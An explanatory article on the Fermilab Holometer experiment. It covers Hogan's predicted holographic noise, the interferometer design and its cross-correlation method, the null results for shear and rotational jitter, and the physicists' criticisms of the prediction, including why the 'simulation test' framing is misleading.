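# The Fermilab Holometer and the claim that it tested whether we live in a simulation

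## The holographic principle and Hogan's prediction of holographic noise

The Fermilab Holometer was a pair of laser interferometers with 40-metre arms. An interferometer splits a laser beam along two arms and recombines it, and the brightness of the recombined light changes when the difference between the arm lengths changes. A small team of physicists built the Holometer at Fermilab, the US particle-physics laboratory near Chicago, to look for a tiny random jitter in the positions of objects. Craig Hogan, a physicist at Fermilab and the University of Chicago, had predicted this jitter from ideas about quantum gravity and called it holographic noise. The team found none in its first result of December 2015 or in two more sensitive analyses since.

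Many people know the Holometer as a test of whether we live in a computer simulation, mostly because of how people described the experiment. Michael Moyer, in Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Holographic Universe?*, wrote that Hogan's noise would mean the universe is digital. Aaron Chou, who led the project with Hogan, compared space to a screen that looks smooth until one gets close enough to see the pixels. A world made of pixels sounds like a world inside a computer, but Hogan's prediction was narrower. It starts from the Planck scale and the holographic principle.

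### The Planck scale and the holographic principle

Physicists describe matter with quantum mechanics and gravity with general relativity, and they expect the two theories to conflict at distances near the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. The Planck length is √(ħG/c³), where G is the gravitational constant, which sets the strength of gravity, c is the speed of light, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, which sets the size of quantum effects. Light crosses this length in the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds.

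In quantum mechanics, the more tightly one confines a particle, the more energy it has. A particle in a box smaller than the Planck length would have so much energy that it would form a black hole bigger than the box. A black hole smaller than the Planck length would have less than a single quantum of energy. Quantum mechanics and general relativity together therefore give no sensible answer at that scale, though this doesn't prove that space comes in pieces one Planck length wide. Direct experiment is hopeless too, because Moyer estimates that the necessary particle accelerator would be about the size of the Milky Way.

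The best theoretical clue comes from black holes. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking worked out that a black hole has an entropy. Entropy measures how many different internal states could lie behind the same outward appearance, and so how much information an object can hold. For a black hole it is a quarter of the area A of the horizon, the surface from within which nothing escapes, in units of the Planck length squared:

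S = A / 4l_P²

This formula is odd because it depends on area, whereas one would expect a container's capacity to grow with its volume. Gerard 't Hooft and Leonard Susskind conjectured in the 1990s that the same limit holds for any region of space, with or without a black hole. This conjecture is called the holographic principle, and Raphael Bousso later gave it a more general form. It limits the entropy of a sphere one metre in radius to about 10⁷⁰, whereas one unit of entropy for every Planck-length cube would give about 10¹⁰⁵.

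If the area of a region's boundary limits what the region can contain, then a description of everything inside can fit on the boundary. The principle is called holographic because a hologram is a flat film that stores a three-dimensional image. The word refers to this encoding and doesn't imply that the world is fake. Popular accounts blurred this distinction early on. *Hogan's holometer*, an October 2010 article in the magazine *Symmetry*, said the instrument would "directly measure whether our reality is an illusion". Some physicists do think that space itself emerges from information on such surfaces, but that would not make the objects in it any less real.

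Most theorists accept the principle, although no experiment has tested it. They do not agree on what it implies for a laboratory on Earth, where gravity is weak and space is almost flat. Hogan tried to work out those implications.

### The argument from diffraction

A limit on the information in a region does not by itself imply any jitter, so Hogan needed further assumptions to predict one. He set these out most fully in a 2009 paper, *Holographic Noise in Interferometers*.

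Hogan began with a shortest possible wavelength, λ₀, close to the Planck length. Many physicists suspect that a cutoff of this kind exists, but it is hard to reconcile with relativity because observers in relative motion disagree about lengths. Hogan conceded that his effect violates Lorentz invariance, the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, but argued that earlier tests would have missed this kind of violation.

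Hogan's prediction depends mainly on a further assumption of his own, that waves of this minimum wavelength carry all the information there is about where separated bodies are relative to each other. He describes the carrier wave as a tool for calculation. It is not a light wave or a wave in any known field.

What follows is ordinary optics. A wave that starts out confined to a width a spreads sideways as it travels, and after a distance L the spread is about λ₀L/2πa. Confining the wave more tightly at the start makes it spread more later. The best compromise comes when the two widths are equal, which gives a sideways uncertainty of

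σ = √(λ₀L / 2π)

For a laser beam with a wavelength of one micrometre travelling 39 metres, this comes to about 2.5 millimetres. Hogan applies the formula, which is undisputed for light, to the position of a mirror.

Hogan derives the wavelength λ₀ from the entropy of black holes, which is one unit for each square of horizon with sides of two Planck lengths. A confined wave has one independent state per wavelength in each direction, so the number of states matches the entropy if λ₀ is twice the Planck length. The entropy formula is accepted physics, but using it to calibrate these waves is a guess, and Hogan wrote that the derivation "falls short of a rigorous proof".

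The Holometer's arms were close to 39 metres long. Putting L = 39 m and λ₀ = 3.2 × 10⁻³⁵ m into the formula gives σ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ m, which is about a sixtieth of the radius of a proton but nearly 10¹⁸ Planck lengths. The uncertainty is so much larger than the Planck length because the formula takes a square root, which makes σ roughly the geometric mean of λ₀ and L.

A simpler picture, a random walk, gives almost the same number. An earlier paper, *Measurement of Quantum Fluctuations in Geometry* (Hogan, 2007), describes the beam splitter, the half-silvered mirror that divides the laser beam, as taking a sideways step of about one Planck length every Planck time. It takes 2.4 × 10³⁶ steps while light travels 39 metres. Random steps mostly cancel, so the typical distance from the start is the step length times the square root of the number of steps, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ m. This is larger than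 the diffraction figure by a factor of √π. In Hogan's account, the light's round trip through the apparatus limits how far the wandering can build up. *Quantum Geometry and Interferometry* (Hogan, 2012) gives the equivalent speed for a laboratory a few metres across as about one centimetre per year, similar to the speed of continental drift.

Standard theory predicts a far smaller jitter than Hogan does. Ohkyung Kwon, a physicist at the University of Chicago, and Hogan calculated in *Interferometric Tests of Planckian Quantum Geometry Models* (2014) that, under the usual quantum treatment of gravity, the fluctuations average out across the width of a laser beam, leaving about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ m over an arm four kilometres long. Hogan's figure for an arm a hundredth of that length is almost thirteen orders of magnitude larger. Detecting the jitter with the Holometer would therefore have been evidence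 for his extra assumptions and for a departure from standard theory.

Hogan had a separate reason for expecting an uncertainty of this size. He considered a black hole of radius R at the centre of a huge sphere of photographic film of radius L. The hole slowly evaporates, emitting about (R/l_P)² particles, and each leaves a spot on the film. If the spots had perfectly sharp positions, the film would record more information than the hole ever held. Hogan found that the two amounts of information match if the positions are uncertain by at least Ll_P/R. Ordinary quantum mechanics already blurs each spot by at least R. Multiplying the two limits gives an uncertainty whose square is at least Ll_P, which doesn't depend on R. Hogan inferred that the uncertainty belongs to flat space itself and would exist without the black hole. This inference is a conjecture, as he said. The calculation also leaves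 out numerical factors, so it supports only the rough size of the effect.

The experiment also depends on the assumption that nearby bodies jitter together. If each atom in a mirror moved independently, the motion would average out over the surface and no instrument could detect it. Hogan called this shared motion perhaps the most radical part of the idea. It also gave him a way to test the idea, since two interferometers side by side should register the same jitter.

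### Positions that do not commute

Hogan (2010), in *Interferometers as Probes of Planckian Quantum Geometry*, gave the prediction a different theoretical basis. In quantum mechanics, each measurable quantity corresponds to an operator, a mathematical operation on the state of a system. Two operators commute if applying them in either order gives the same result. A particle's position and momentum along the same line do not commute, so no state has exact values of both. Its positions along two different directions do commute, so standard theory allows an object to have both an exact northward position and an exact eastward one.

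Hogan proposed that for massive bodies this is not quite true. In his model

x₁x₂ − x₂x₁ = i(C l_P)²

where x₁ and x₂ are positions along two perpendicular directions, i is the square root of −1 and C is a number near one. For directions at some other angle the right-hand side shrinks in proportion to the sine of the angle.

On its own this would blur positions by about a Planck length, far too little to measure. Hogan therefore also proposed that the mismatch recurs at every Planck time and accumulates while light travels out and back along an arm. He posited the resulting equation "in the spirit of the Bohr atom model" rather than deriving it from a deeper theory. Niels Bohr's early model of the atom gave correct numbers before anyone had the theory behind them. Hogan told Moyer that his own approach was "a slight cheat because I don't have a theory".

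Black hole entropy again sets the scale. The variance of the difference between the arm lengths, meaning the square of its typical jitter, is 4l_P L/π. For 39-metre arms the typical jitter is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ m, exactly twice the 2009 figure. The main version in Kwon and Hogan implies about 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ m. Hogan stressed that the prediction has no adjustable parameters, which is correct within each version. But the predicted jitter changed by a factor of two as he changed the assumptions, so any one value is better treated as an estimate. He also said that the true level might differ by a factor of order one.

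In both the 2009 and 2010 models, light bouncing back and forth between two parallel mirrors would register no jitter, so detecting it requires comparing two directions. In the 2009 model, this is because diffraction spreads a wave sideways but leaves its position along the direction of travel sharp. In the 2010 model, it is because an operator always commutes with itself, so repeated measurements along one line reveal nothing new.

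A Michelson interferometer, which has two arms at right angles, makes this comparison. The beam splitter reflects one beam as it enters its arm and the other as it returns from its arm. With 39-metre arms, the two reflections happen about 260 nanoseconds apart. The output therefore depends on the beam splitter's position along one direction at the first reflection and along the perpendicular direction at the second.

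This also explains how such an effect could have gone unnoticed. Light travels normally in Hogan's models, so astronomers timing gamma rays from distant explosions would see nothing unusual. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, has much longer arms than the Holometer, but it gets much of its sensitivity from bouncing light about a hundred times within each arm. These bounces magnify the effect of a gravitational wave but not that of a jitter that appears only between arms.

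### The unexplained noise in GEO600

GEO600, a smaller gravitational-wave detector near Hannover, looked more promising. This German-British interferometer has 600-metre arms that fold the light path only once, and Hogan had singled it out as a test in 2007. Physicists express the noise in such detectors as strain, the change in length divided by the length. In *Indeterminacy of Holographic Quantum Geometry*, Hogan (2008) predicted a strain noise of 1.6 × 10⁻²² per square root of a hertz, rising at frequencies below 550 hertz. He reported that this appeared to roughly account for noise the GEO600 team could not explain between about 300 and 1400 hertz.

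The coincidence brought the idea to public attention. On 3 February 2009, the GEO600 team announced in *Gravitational wave detector in Hannover tests holographic Universe* that it would shift the detector's best sensitivity to higher frequencies to see whether the noise also appeared there. The team added that even finding it there would not prove Hogan right.

The evidence for the noise was thin. Hogan knew of it through a private communication from a member of the team, and the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder noted in her blog post *Holographic Noise* that the detection was still unpublished in March 2009. Accounts also differed on the frequencies. Hossenfelder gave 300 to 1500 hertz, while *Fluctuations of spacetime and holographic noise in atomic interferometry* (2009) gives 500 to about 1000 hertz.

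Hartmut Grote of the GEO600 team told Hossenfelder, who blogged as Bee (2009), that the part of the unexplained noise between 150 and 300 hertz had vanished when the team read out the signal by a different method (*Update on the GEO 600 "Mystery Noise"*). *GEO 600 and the GEO-HF upgrade program* (Dooley, Leong and colleagues, 2015) describes what was probably the same change, made in 2009, which cut the influence of one kind of electronic noise by a factor of 50. Hogan had already stopped claiming to explain the noise at the lowest frequencies. In the 2009 paper he called the predicted rise an error and instead predicted the same, lower level of noise, 0.92 × 10⁻²², at all frequencies the detector measured. Grote said the team had not yet tested for this flat noise.

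The question was still open in 2014. Kwon and Hogan wrote that the GEO600 data were consistent with unidentified flat noise close to their estimate, which was now 1.23 × 10⁻²². They relied on a rough analysis from a seminar at Fermilab and acknowledged that it is hard to list every ordinary source of noise in such a detector. For example, Dooley and colleagues report that when the team doubled the light power in GEO600, more noise of unknown origin appeared below about 1 kilohertz. Unexplained noise is common in these detectors, so an excess in one of them is weak evidence for new physics, even when its size is close to the prediction.

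Hogan had recognised in 2009 that, with a single detector, one can identify holographic noise only after accounting for all other sources of noise. He proposed putting two interferometers almost in the same place and looking for noise common to both.

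## How the Holometer worked and what it found

### Turning length into brightness

In each of the Holometer's two Michelson interferometers, mirrors at the ends of the arms reflected the light back to the beam splitter. Where the crests of one returning beam met the troughs of the other, the beams cancelled. Leaving aside a little stray light, the output power is

P = P₀ sin²(2πX / λ)

where P₀ is the power falling on the beam splitter, X is the difference between the arm lengths and λ is the wavelength of the light, 1,064 nanometres.

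When X is zero the output is dark, and near that point a tiny change in X barely changes the brightness. The team therefore held each instrument about one nanometre away from darkness, where the brightness changes in proportion to X. A control system kept it there by adjusting the end mirrors, but corrected only motions slower than about 700 hertz, so it could not cancel jitter occurring millions of times a second. At this setting, a change of 10⁻¹⁷ metres in X, roughly the size of Hogan's predicted jitter, alters the output by between one and two billionths of a watt, out of about 0.2 watts.

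The main obstacle to measuring such a change is shot noise, the random variation in brightness that occurs because light arrives as separate photons. Its relative size falls as the square root of the power, so more light gives a better measurement. Each laser supplied only about one watt. Because the output was nearly dark, almost all the light came back towards the laser, and an extra mirror there sent it back into the instrument. The power built up to about two kilowatts, or roughly 10²² photons reaching the beam splitter every second. Even then, the shot noise was equivalent to a motion of 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres per square root of a hertz, about 300 times larger than the jitter the team was looking for.

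### Why there were two instruments

The second interferometer that Hogan had proposed made it possible to recover a signal this far below the noise. Suppose that the space around both instruments jitters by an amount s, and that each instrument adds independent noise of its own, n₁ or n₂. The product of the two outputs is

(s + n₁)(s + n₂) = s² + s n₁ + s n₂ + n₁n₂

The term s² is never negative, so averaging does not remove it. The other terms average toward zero because they are negative as often as they are positive. Kwon and Hogan explain that after N measurements, the average of the unrelated noise has shrunk in proportion to 1/√N, while the shared part has stayed the same.

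The team did this averaging separately at each frequency, which gives the cross-spectrum, a measure of the noise that two instruments share. Noise that reaches both instruments in step appears in the cross-spectrum's real part, and noise that reaches one a quarter of a cycle late appears in its imaginary part. The jitter Hogan originally proposed would move both instruments at the same time, so the team looked for it in the real part and used the imaginary part as a check on the noise.

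The method works only if the instruments share nothing else. "They really had to be independent systems," said Stephan Meyer, who designed much of the hardware, in the University of Chicago's *Experiment Probes Nature of Space and Time* (2016). LIGO had already cross-correlated two interferometers at its site in Hanford, Washington, but they shared a vacuum system, and low-frequency noise from their surroundings complicated the analysis. The Holometer team extended the technique to much higher frequencies. In *Broadband limits on stochastic length fluctuations from a pair of table-top interferometers* (2024), Patra, Aiello and colleagues credit the team with pioneering the approach they later used themselves.

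### The design

*The Holometer* (Chou, Glass and colleagues, 2016) describes the apparatus. The instrument stood in a disused beamline tunnel at Fermilab, under at least two and a half metres of gravel and earth, with one arm of each of its two interferometers running at right angles to the tunnel. The arms were 39 metres long and the two beam splitters were 0.9 metres apart. Each interferometer had its own vacuum system, laser, optics table and electronics. A shared clock cable could have carried noise from one to the other, so each digitiser took its timing from its own GPS receiver and sent its data to the central computer through optical fibre. The clocks drifted apart by about ten nanoseconds, which weakened any shared signal by less than 10 per cent in the frequency range that mattered.

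The beam splitters had to be close together because Hogan expected bodies to jitter together only when the distance between them is much shorter than an arm. The gap of 0.9 metres would have reduced the predicted signal by about 2 per cent. If the team had found a signal, they could have tested it by moving the instruments more than an arm's length apart, which should have made a holographic signal disappear.

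The Holometer worked at megahertz frequencies, whereas gravitational-wave detectors work mostly below a few kilohertz. The team chose this range partly because ground vibrations and sound are strong at low frequencies and largely absent above one megahertz. The predicted jitter also changes in about the time light takes to cross the apparatus, so the team had to sample the output faster than that. Light crosses one arm in about 130 nanoseconds, the inverse of which is about 7.6 megahertz. This report and the team's 2016 and 2017 papers use "light-crossing time" for this one-way trip, but the team's 2015 paper uses it for the round trip, which gives 3.8 megahertz.

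### How large a signal the team expected

Chou, Gustafson and colleagues (2015), in *First measurements of high frequency cross-spectra from a pair of large Michelson interferometers*, tested a definite version of Hogan's prediction. It gives the power of the jitter, meaning its squared size per hertz, at each frequency f:

PSD(f) = (t_P / √π) × L² × [sin(x) / x]², where x = 2πLf / c

Here t_P is the Planck time, L is the arm length, and sinc(x) means sin(x)/x. At low frequencies the bracket equals one, and the formula gives 4.64 × 10⁻⁴¹ m²/Hz. The power falls to about 80 per cent of this at one megahertz and 37 per cent at two megahertz. It reaches zero at 3.8 megahertz, where one cycle lasts as long as the light's round trip. The main version in Kwon and Hogan has the same shape and twice the power, so data that exclude the weaker version also exclude theirs.

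The shot noise power is (2.1 × 10⁻¹⁸)², or 4.4 × 10⁻³⁶ m²/Hz. The predicted signal is therefore about 10⁻⁵ of the noise:

4.64 × 10⁻⁴¹ / 4.4 × 10⁻³⁶ ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻⁵

The number of independent measurements is the observing time multiplied by the range of frequencies. For 145 hours and 700 kilohertz this is 3.7 × 10¹¹, and averaging reduces the unrelated noise by the square root of that number, about 6 × 10⁵. Multiplying the two figures gives

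1.05 × 10⁻⁵ × 6 × 10⁵ ≈ 6

The predicted signal would therefore be about six standard deviations above zero, where one standard deviation is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. The full calculation, which gives more weight to the frequencies where the signal should be strongest, gave 6.2 standard deviations. About 70 per cent of the expected evidence came from frequencies between one and two megahertz. After roughly four hours of data, the remaining noise would have fallen to the size of the predicted signal.

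### Checking that the instrument could detect a signal

A null result is informative only if the instrument would have detected the jitter if it existed. To calibrate the length scale, the team shook the end mirrors by about 10⁻¹¹ metres a thousand times a second and compared the response with the known wavelength of the laser. The devices could not move the mirrors at megahertz frequencies, so the team separately measured how the light detectors responded at those frequencies. The resulting uncertainty in the sensitivity was less than 10 per cent.

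A more direct test used the slight vibrations that heat causes in the mirrors and beam splitters at room temperature, at frequencies about 226 kilohertz apart. The team recovered these vibrations by cross-correlating the signals from two light detectors on the same interferometer, and their strength was within a factor of two of what the temperature implies. This is too rough for a precise calibration, but it shows that the method can detect real motion beneath the shot noise at these frequencies. The team also shone synchronised flashing lights on the detectors of both interferometers to confirm that the electronics would preserve a shared signal.

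The two interferometers also picked up some of the same ordinary noise. Chris Stoughton, a Fermilab scientist on the experiment, said in Fermilab's *Holometer rules out first theory of space-time correlations* that the instrument picked up wind and traffic, and that the team would take data, remove what noise it could and run the machine again. Below about one megahertz, the two lasers picked up common electrical interference. The team discarded the affected frequencies, which it identified using separate monitoring channels so that the choice could not bias the search.

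Interference shared by both instruments could in principle have cancelled a real signal. But in the frequencies the team kept, any correlated laser noise was less than 3 per cent of the predicted jitter. The monitors could not rule out interference that entered both instruments by an unknown route, but to hide the signal, it would have needed the opposite sign and nearly the same strength across the whole frequency range. *Searching for MHz Gravitational Waves from Harmonic Sources* (2020), a later analysis of Holometer data, reports that extensive checks found no unknown shared noise above one megahertz.

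### The first result, December 2015

The team took the first 145 hours of data in July and August 2015. The combined signal was 1.1 standard deviations from zero, well within the range of chance. The model predicted 6.2. The difference excludes the model at 5.1 standard deviations, or 4.6 after allowing for the calibration error. If the model were correct, a result this low would occur by chance only about twice in a million attempts.

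Chou and colleagues also set an upper limit on the jitter's power, which at 95 per cent confidence is less than 44 per cent of the predicted value. Power is proportional to the square of size, so this still allows a jitter about two-thirds as large as predicted. Hogan's figure was only an estimate, so a somewhat weaker version of his prediction could still be correct. The limit also assumes that the jitter has the spectrum the team tested. In April 2016 the University of Chicago announced that there is no quantum jitter in space, a stronger claim than these data support.

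### The full straight-arm data

The team kept the instrument running until February 2016 and collected 704 hours of data, including the original 145. *Interferometric Constraints on Quantum Geometrical Shear Noise Correlations* (Chou, Glass and colleagues, 2017) uses the full data set to test a broader family of models. All predict shear noise, the pattern of jitter that would follow if positions along two perpendicular directions did not commute.

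The analysis uses strain, whose power per hertz has units of time, so one can compare it directly with the Planck time. The model is

h²(f) = β₁ sinc²(πLf / c) + β₂ sinc²(2πLf / c)

β₁ is the amplitude of a jitter that stays correlated for one light-crossing time, and β₂ is the amplitude of one that stays correlated for the round trip. The straight-arm layout provides only these two time scales. If the holographic limit on information sets the strength of the noise, then β₁ + β₂/2 should be about one Planck time.

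The data were consistent with both amplitudes being zero. At two standard deviations, β₁ was below 0.10 Planck times and β₂ below 0.25. Even if both amplitudes were at their limits, the sum would be only about 0.23 Planck times, less than a quarter of the prediction. The size of the jitter could be at most about half of what was predicted.

The 2015 model is a special case of this family, with β₁ equal to zero and β₂ equal to 1/√π, or 0.56, Planck times. The 2015 limit of 44 per cent of that value is also 0.25 Planck times, so the limit on β₂ did not become numerically tighter, despite nearly five times as much data. But the team no longer had to assume that β₁ was zero, which made it much harder to rescue the shear idea by changing how long the jitter stays correlated.

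### Bending an arm to detect rotation

By then, Hogan, Kwon and Richardson (2016) had proposed in *Statistical Model of Exotic Rotational Correlations in Emergent Space-Time* that the jitter is purely rotational. Unlike Hogan's earlier model, this one respects Lorentz invariance. In each Planck time, space at every distance from the beam splitter shifts sideways by about one Planck length, as if twisting around it. The shifts add up as a random walk, as they did in the earlier model.

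The original Holometer could not have detected these shifts, because its light travelled straight out from the beam splitter and straight back, and the shifts were always at right angles to that path. Similarly, swinging a rod around one end moves the other end sideways without changing the rod's length.

The team therefore rebuilt the instruments and placed a mirror near the middle of one arm of each, turning the light through 90 degrees. Beyond the bend, the light no longer moves directly away from the beam splitter, so all of each sideways shift lies along its path just after the bend, and about 70 per cent does at the end mirror. An ordinary steady rotation would still produce no signal, because its effects on the outward and return trips cancel. In Hogan's model, the effects of the shifts do not cancel, because the returning light passes through more of the successive shifts than the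 outgoing light does. Bending both arms would have given four times the signal power, but bending one let the team reuse most of the apparatus.

*Interferometric Constraints on Spacelike Coherent Rotational Fluctuations* (Richardson, Kwon and colleagues; preprint 2020, journal publication 2021) reports 1,098 hours of data from five runs between April 2017 and August 2019. The team worked mostly at night, because sunlight warmed the vacuum tubes and pushed the mirrors out of alignment.

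In the first 125 hours of data, the two instruments appeared to share noise between 6.5 and 13 megahertz, but only in the imaginary part of the cross-spectrum. The rotational model allows a signal in both parts, but the apparent signal looked nothing like the spectrum the model predicted. Its significance was hard to judge because the team had noticed the pattern only after looking at the data.

The team took another 113 hours of data in the same configuration, then 141 hours with one instrument or the other set on the opposite side of its dark point. This setting reverses the sign of the response to a real change in length but leaves electronic noise unchanged, which helps identify the source of a correlation. Neither run clearly reproduced the effect. By then the lasers had been used for more than 30,000 hours and were losing power too quickly for the team to continue. The team had them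 refurbished and took most of the remaining data in 2019. The combined data set ruled the effect out.

The final cross-spectrum, averaged from 1.1 to 20 megahertz, had a real part of 0.01 ± 0.01 Planck times and an imaginary part of −0.01 ± 0.01. The strength of the signal in the rotational model depends on one number, which should be about one Planck time. Richardson and colleagues found that this number is below 0.25 Planck times at 95 per cent confidence.

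This limit covers only rotation about the vertical axis, because all the light paths lay in a horizontal plane. In more general models, rotations about different axes do not commute. Testing those models requires an interferometer with light paths in all three dimensions, which the Holometer never had.

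## Was the prediction well founded, and what did the null result exclude?

Several prominent physicists thought the Holometer was a mistake before it took any data, and the null result didn't change their minds. When the team announced the result in December 2015, Sabine Hossenfelder wrote on her blog, Backreaction, that the experiment "teaches us nothing" and had wasted time and money. She raises most of the objections in the dispute, some much stronger than others.

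### An experiment without a theory

Hossenfelder's main complaint was that Hogan had no mathematically consistent theory. Changing known physics to produce a new effect usually creates a conflict with some existing measurement. Someone working from a hunch has not checked for this, so the hunch is probably wrong. She quoted the "slight cheat" remark that Hogan had made to Moyer.

Hogan acknowledged that the experiment had no standard theory to test. His slides for a Fermilab planning retreat in April 2010 list this as the programme's main weakness, and add: "No argument is conclusive: motivates an experiment!" In *Scientific American* he said that the work was only a first step, that gravitational theorists could work out the explanation, and that theorists had accepted quantum mechanics only because puzzling data forced them to. *The Fermilab Holometer*, the team's funding proposal (Chou,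 Hogan and colleagues, 2009), calls the link to fundamental theory "heuristic" but argues that a field with so little data would benefit from any new measurement at Planck sensitivity.

The comparison with quantum mechanics is only partly apt. The physicists who developed quantum mechanics were trying to explain measurements that contradicted existing theory, such as the spectrum of light from hot objects. Hogan's closest equivalent was the unexplained noise in GEO600, which was weak evidence. Hossenfelder was right that a search is unlikely to succeed when neither a theory nor a well-established anomaly supports it.

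But she also wrote, wrongly, that the Holometer couldn't rule anything out because there was no model to test. The team tested a formula with a definite shape and strength, and the data excluded it. A formula can be false whether or not it follows from a deeper theory. Raymond Tomlin, a member of the team, made a similar point in the 2012 *Science* article *Sparks Fly Over Shoestring Test Of 'Holographic Principle'*. He said that a discovery would win a Nobel Prize and that otherwise "you set a limit", in a passage Orzel reproduced. Yanbei Chen, a theorist at Caltech, told the same magazine that he didn't fully understand the theory but was glad Hogan was attempting a test, as IFLScience later reported.

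### Conflict with relativity and quantum mechanics

Hossenfelder also argued that earlier experiments had ruled out Hogan's models. She said he had made two attempts to construct a theory, and that the first violated Lorentz invariance and the second violated basic properties of quantum mechanics.

Hossenfelder's *Holographic Noise* had illustrated the problem with Lorentz invariance by noting that the whole Earth is one Planck length long for an observer moving fast enough. Any formula that gives the Planck length a special role, as Hogan's does, therefore has to specify who is measuring it. Hogan had conceded this but thought earlier tests would have missed it. Fermilab's Physics Advisory Committee, which advises the laboratory on proposed experiments, took a similar view in November 2009. According to *Physics Advisory Committee Meeting* (2009), it knew of no experiment that had excluded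 the type of noise the Holometer would look for.

An experiment excludes a violation only if it is sensitive to that kind of violation, so Hogan's concession didn't settle the matter. But without a full theory, nobody could work out what else his assumption implied and check those implications against existing data.

The charge about quantum mechanics is harder to assess, because Hossenfelder did not say which properties she meant. She was presumably referring to the model in which positions along perpendicular directions do not commute. This departs from standard quantum mechanics, but the departure was the hypothesis under test, and on its own it is far too small for any experiment to have detected. Hogan's further assumption that the mismatch accumulates as light travels is the weaker part of the model, because he did not derive it.

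### Whether the holographic principle implies noise

Leonard Susskind and Raphael Bousso, two of the theorists most closely associated with the holographic principle, denied that the Holometer could test it. Adrian Cho interviewed both for *Science* in 2012, and *Testing the Holographic Principle* (2012), by the mathematician Peter Woit, includes extracts. Susskind called the idea that the experiment tested anything of interest "silly" and hung up the phone. Bousso's reason was that the holographic principle respects Lorentz invariance, whereas under Hogan's formula an observer in the laboratory and another flying past would disagree about how much the beam splitter jitters. The formula therefore cannot follow from the principle.

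Bousso's argument is sound for the models that Hogan had proposed by then. It shows that the prediction depended on the extra assumptions about waves and positions, which Hogan had stated openly. The argument doesn't apply to the later rotational model, because that model respects Lorentz invariance, but this doesn't mean that the holographic principle implies the model.

A second reason for doubt comes from the standard quantum treatment of weak gravity, which Carney, Karydas and Sivaramakrishnan (2024), in *Response of interferometers to the vacuum of quantum gravity*, applied to an interferometer. In this treatment gravity consists of waves whose energy comes in separate quanta called gravitons. Even in empty space the waves fluctuate slightly, and a wave of wavelength λ stretches and squeezes distances by a fraction of roughly l_P/λ. A wave about as long as the interferometer's arm, L,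 therefore changes the arm's length by about

L × (l_P / L) = l_P

Longer waves have less effect than this. Shorter waves are stronger, but the light passes through many of their crests and troughs, whose effects almost cancel. This leaves the change over about one wavelength, λ × (l_P/λ), which is again a Planck length. The full calculation also gives a total of about 10⁻³⁵ metres. Carney and colleagues looked for infinities that would show the method breaking down and found none at this level of approximation. Kwon and Hogan's 2014 estimate of the standard figure was higher, but neither amount is detectable.

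Hogan's predicted jitter has a mean square of about L × l_P, where L is the arm length and l_P is the Planck length, whereas the standard value is about l_P². Hogan's value is larger by a factor of L/l_P, which equals the light-crossing time divided by the Planck time. Richardson and colleagues give this ratio in their paper on the bent-arm Holometer and acknowledge that it makes the holographic estimate "controversial". For a 39-metre arm, the mean square is 2.4 × 10³⁶ times larger than the standard value, and the jitter itself is about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ times larger.

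Supporters of the large jitter reply that the standard method leaves out the effects of holography. Carney and colleagues answer that string theories are the only holographic models in which physicists can calculate reliably, and that these contain gravitons and so must give the same tiny result. Chou and colleagues had anticipated part of this answer in the Holometer proposal, where they wrote that the best-understood holographic calculations concern a strongly curved kind of space, and that nobody has an equivalent for nearly flat space like ours.

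Ohkyung Kwon, who worked on the Holometer, makes a more positive case for the jitter. *Phenomenology of Holography via Quantum Coherence on Causal Horizons* (Kwon 2022) starts from the recognised problem that standard field theory allows more states than gravity permits. Suppose that a region contained every possible vibration of its quantum fields up to an energy of 200 million electronvolts, a typical scale for the forces inside atomic nuclei. If the region were more than about 60 kilometres across, this much energy would make it collapse into a black hole. Kwon infers that space has fewer independent parts than it seems to, and that distant parts must fluctuate together. But a theory with fewer states need not produce a jitter that an interferometer can detect, and the two sides disagree about this step.

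### The change from shear to rotation

In her 2015 post, Hossenfelder complained that Hogan's models changed whenever someone tested them. Fermilab's press release on the null result already described a new model, in which the jitter was rotational. The published case for it came later, in two main papers by Hogan that appeared in journals in 2017, one of them after circulating as a preprint in 2016. Hossenfelder was wrong on one detail. She wrote that the new ideas needed higher sensitivity, but the press release she quoted called for the same sensitivity in a different layout.

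The new layout made physical sense because the straight-arm instrument could not have detected rotation. The team also had a definite rotational spectrum to test before it began taking bent-arm data in April 2017, so the test was fair. However, the change weakens the general idea behind the models. If holographic jitter can always take a form that the last instrument could not detect, no single null result is strong evidence against it. Richardson and colleagues leave the same possibility open by pointing to models involving all three dimensions that neither version of the Holometer could test.

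### Money and peer review

According to the records, the project went through several rounds of review, although Hossenfelder wrote that she assumed Hogan had obtained his funding by "short-circuiting peer review". Fermilab's particle astrophysics centre reviewed the project informally on 9 June 2009, and the advisory committee heard a presentation later that month and sent back questions. In November, a panel that included gravitational-wave experimenters and a Fermilab theorist examined the proposal. Fermilab (2009) had asked the panel to judge the strength of the scientific case, the chance of success, the risks and the resources needed. The panel's report was favourable but raised concerns, and the committee found the team's answers adequate.

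The committee, though, shared some of Hossenfelder's doubts about the theory. It considered Hogan's arguments plausible but "not grounded in a fundamental theory", and noted that no scientists outside the group were helping to develop them. It recommended that outside theorists critically review the arguments, and that the laboratory go ahead quickly if the verdict was positive. Hogan repeated this condition in his April 2010 slides, which report no outcome from such a review. By then the team had begun full-scale development work at Fermilab.

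The main funding came in 2011 through an Early Career Award to Aaron Chou (Department of Energy, *Aaron S. Chou*, 2021). Moyer put the funding awarded that year at $2 million, and later press reports gave the cost as $2.5 million. This is cheap for particle physics. At its November 2009 meeting, the committee also considered an experiment on particles called kaons whose detector alone would have cost about $50 million. The Holometer's low cost only partly answers Hossenfelder, because she was comparing it with other proposals for testing quantum gravity, though her post doesn't name one that lost out. Chou says that what he learned about quantum noise from the Holometer later helped his searches for dark matter.

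### What the null result excluded

The Holometer team's upper limits on shear noise and on noise from rotation about a vertical axis are about a quarter of the predicted power or lower. Richardson and colleagues also give a limit that doesn't depend on Hogan's models. Any steady noise shared by both bent-arm instruments and spread evenly between 1.1 and 20 megahertz must have a power below 1.03 × 10⁻⁴² m²/Hz. In units of strain, this is just over one per cent of a Planck time. For noise confined to a band as narrow as 10 kilohertz, the limit is much weaker, about 0.46 Planck times.

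These limits provide almost no evidence for or against the holographic principle. If the principle is true and lengths jitter by only a Planck length, as the standard calculation suggests, the Holometer should have produced the null result it did.

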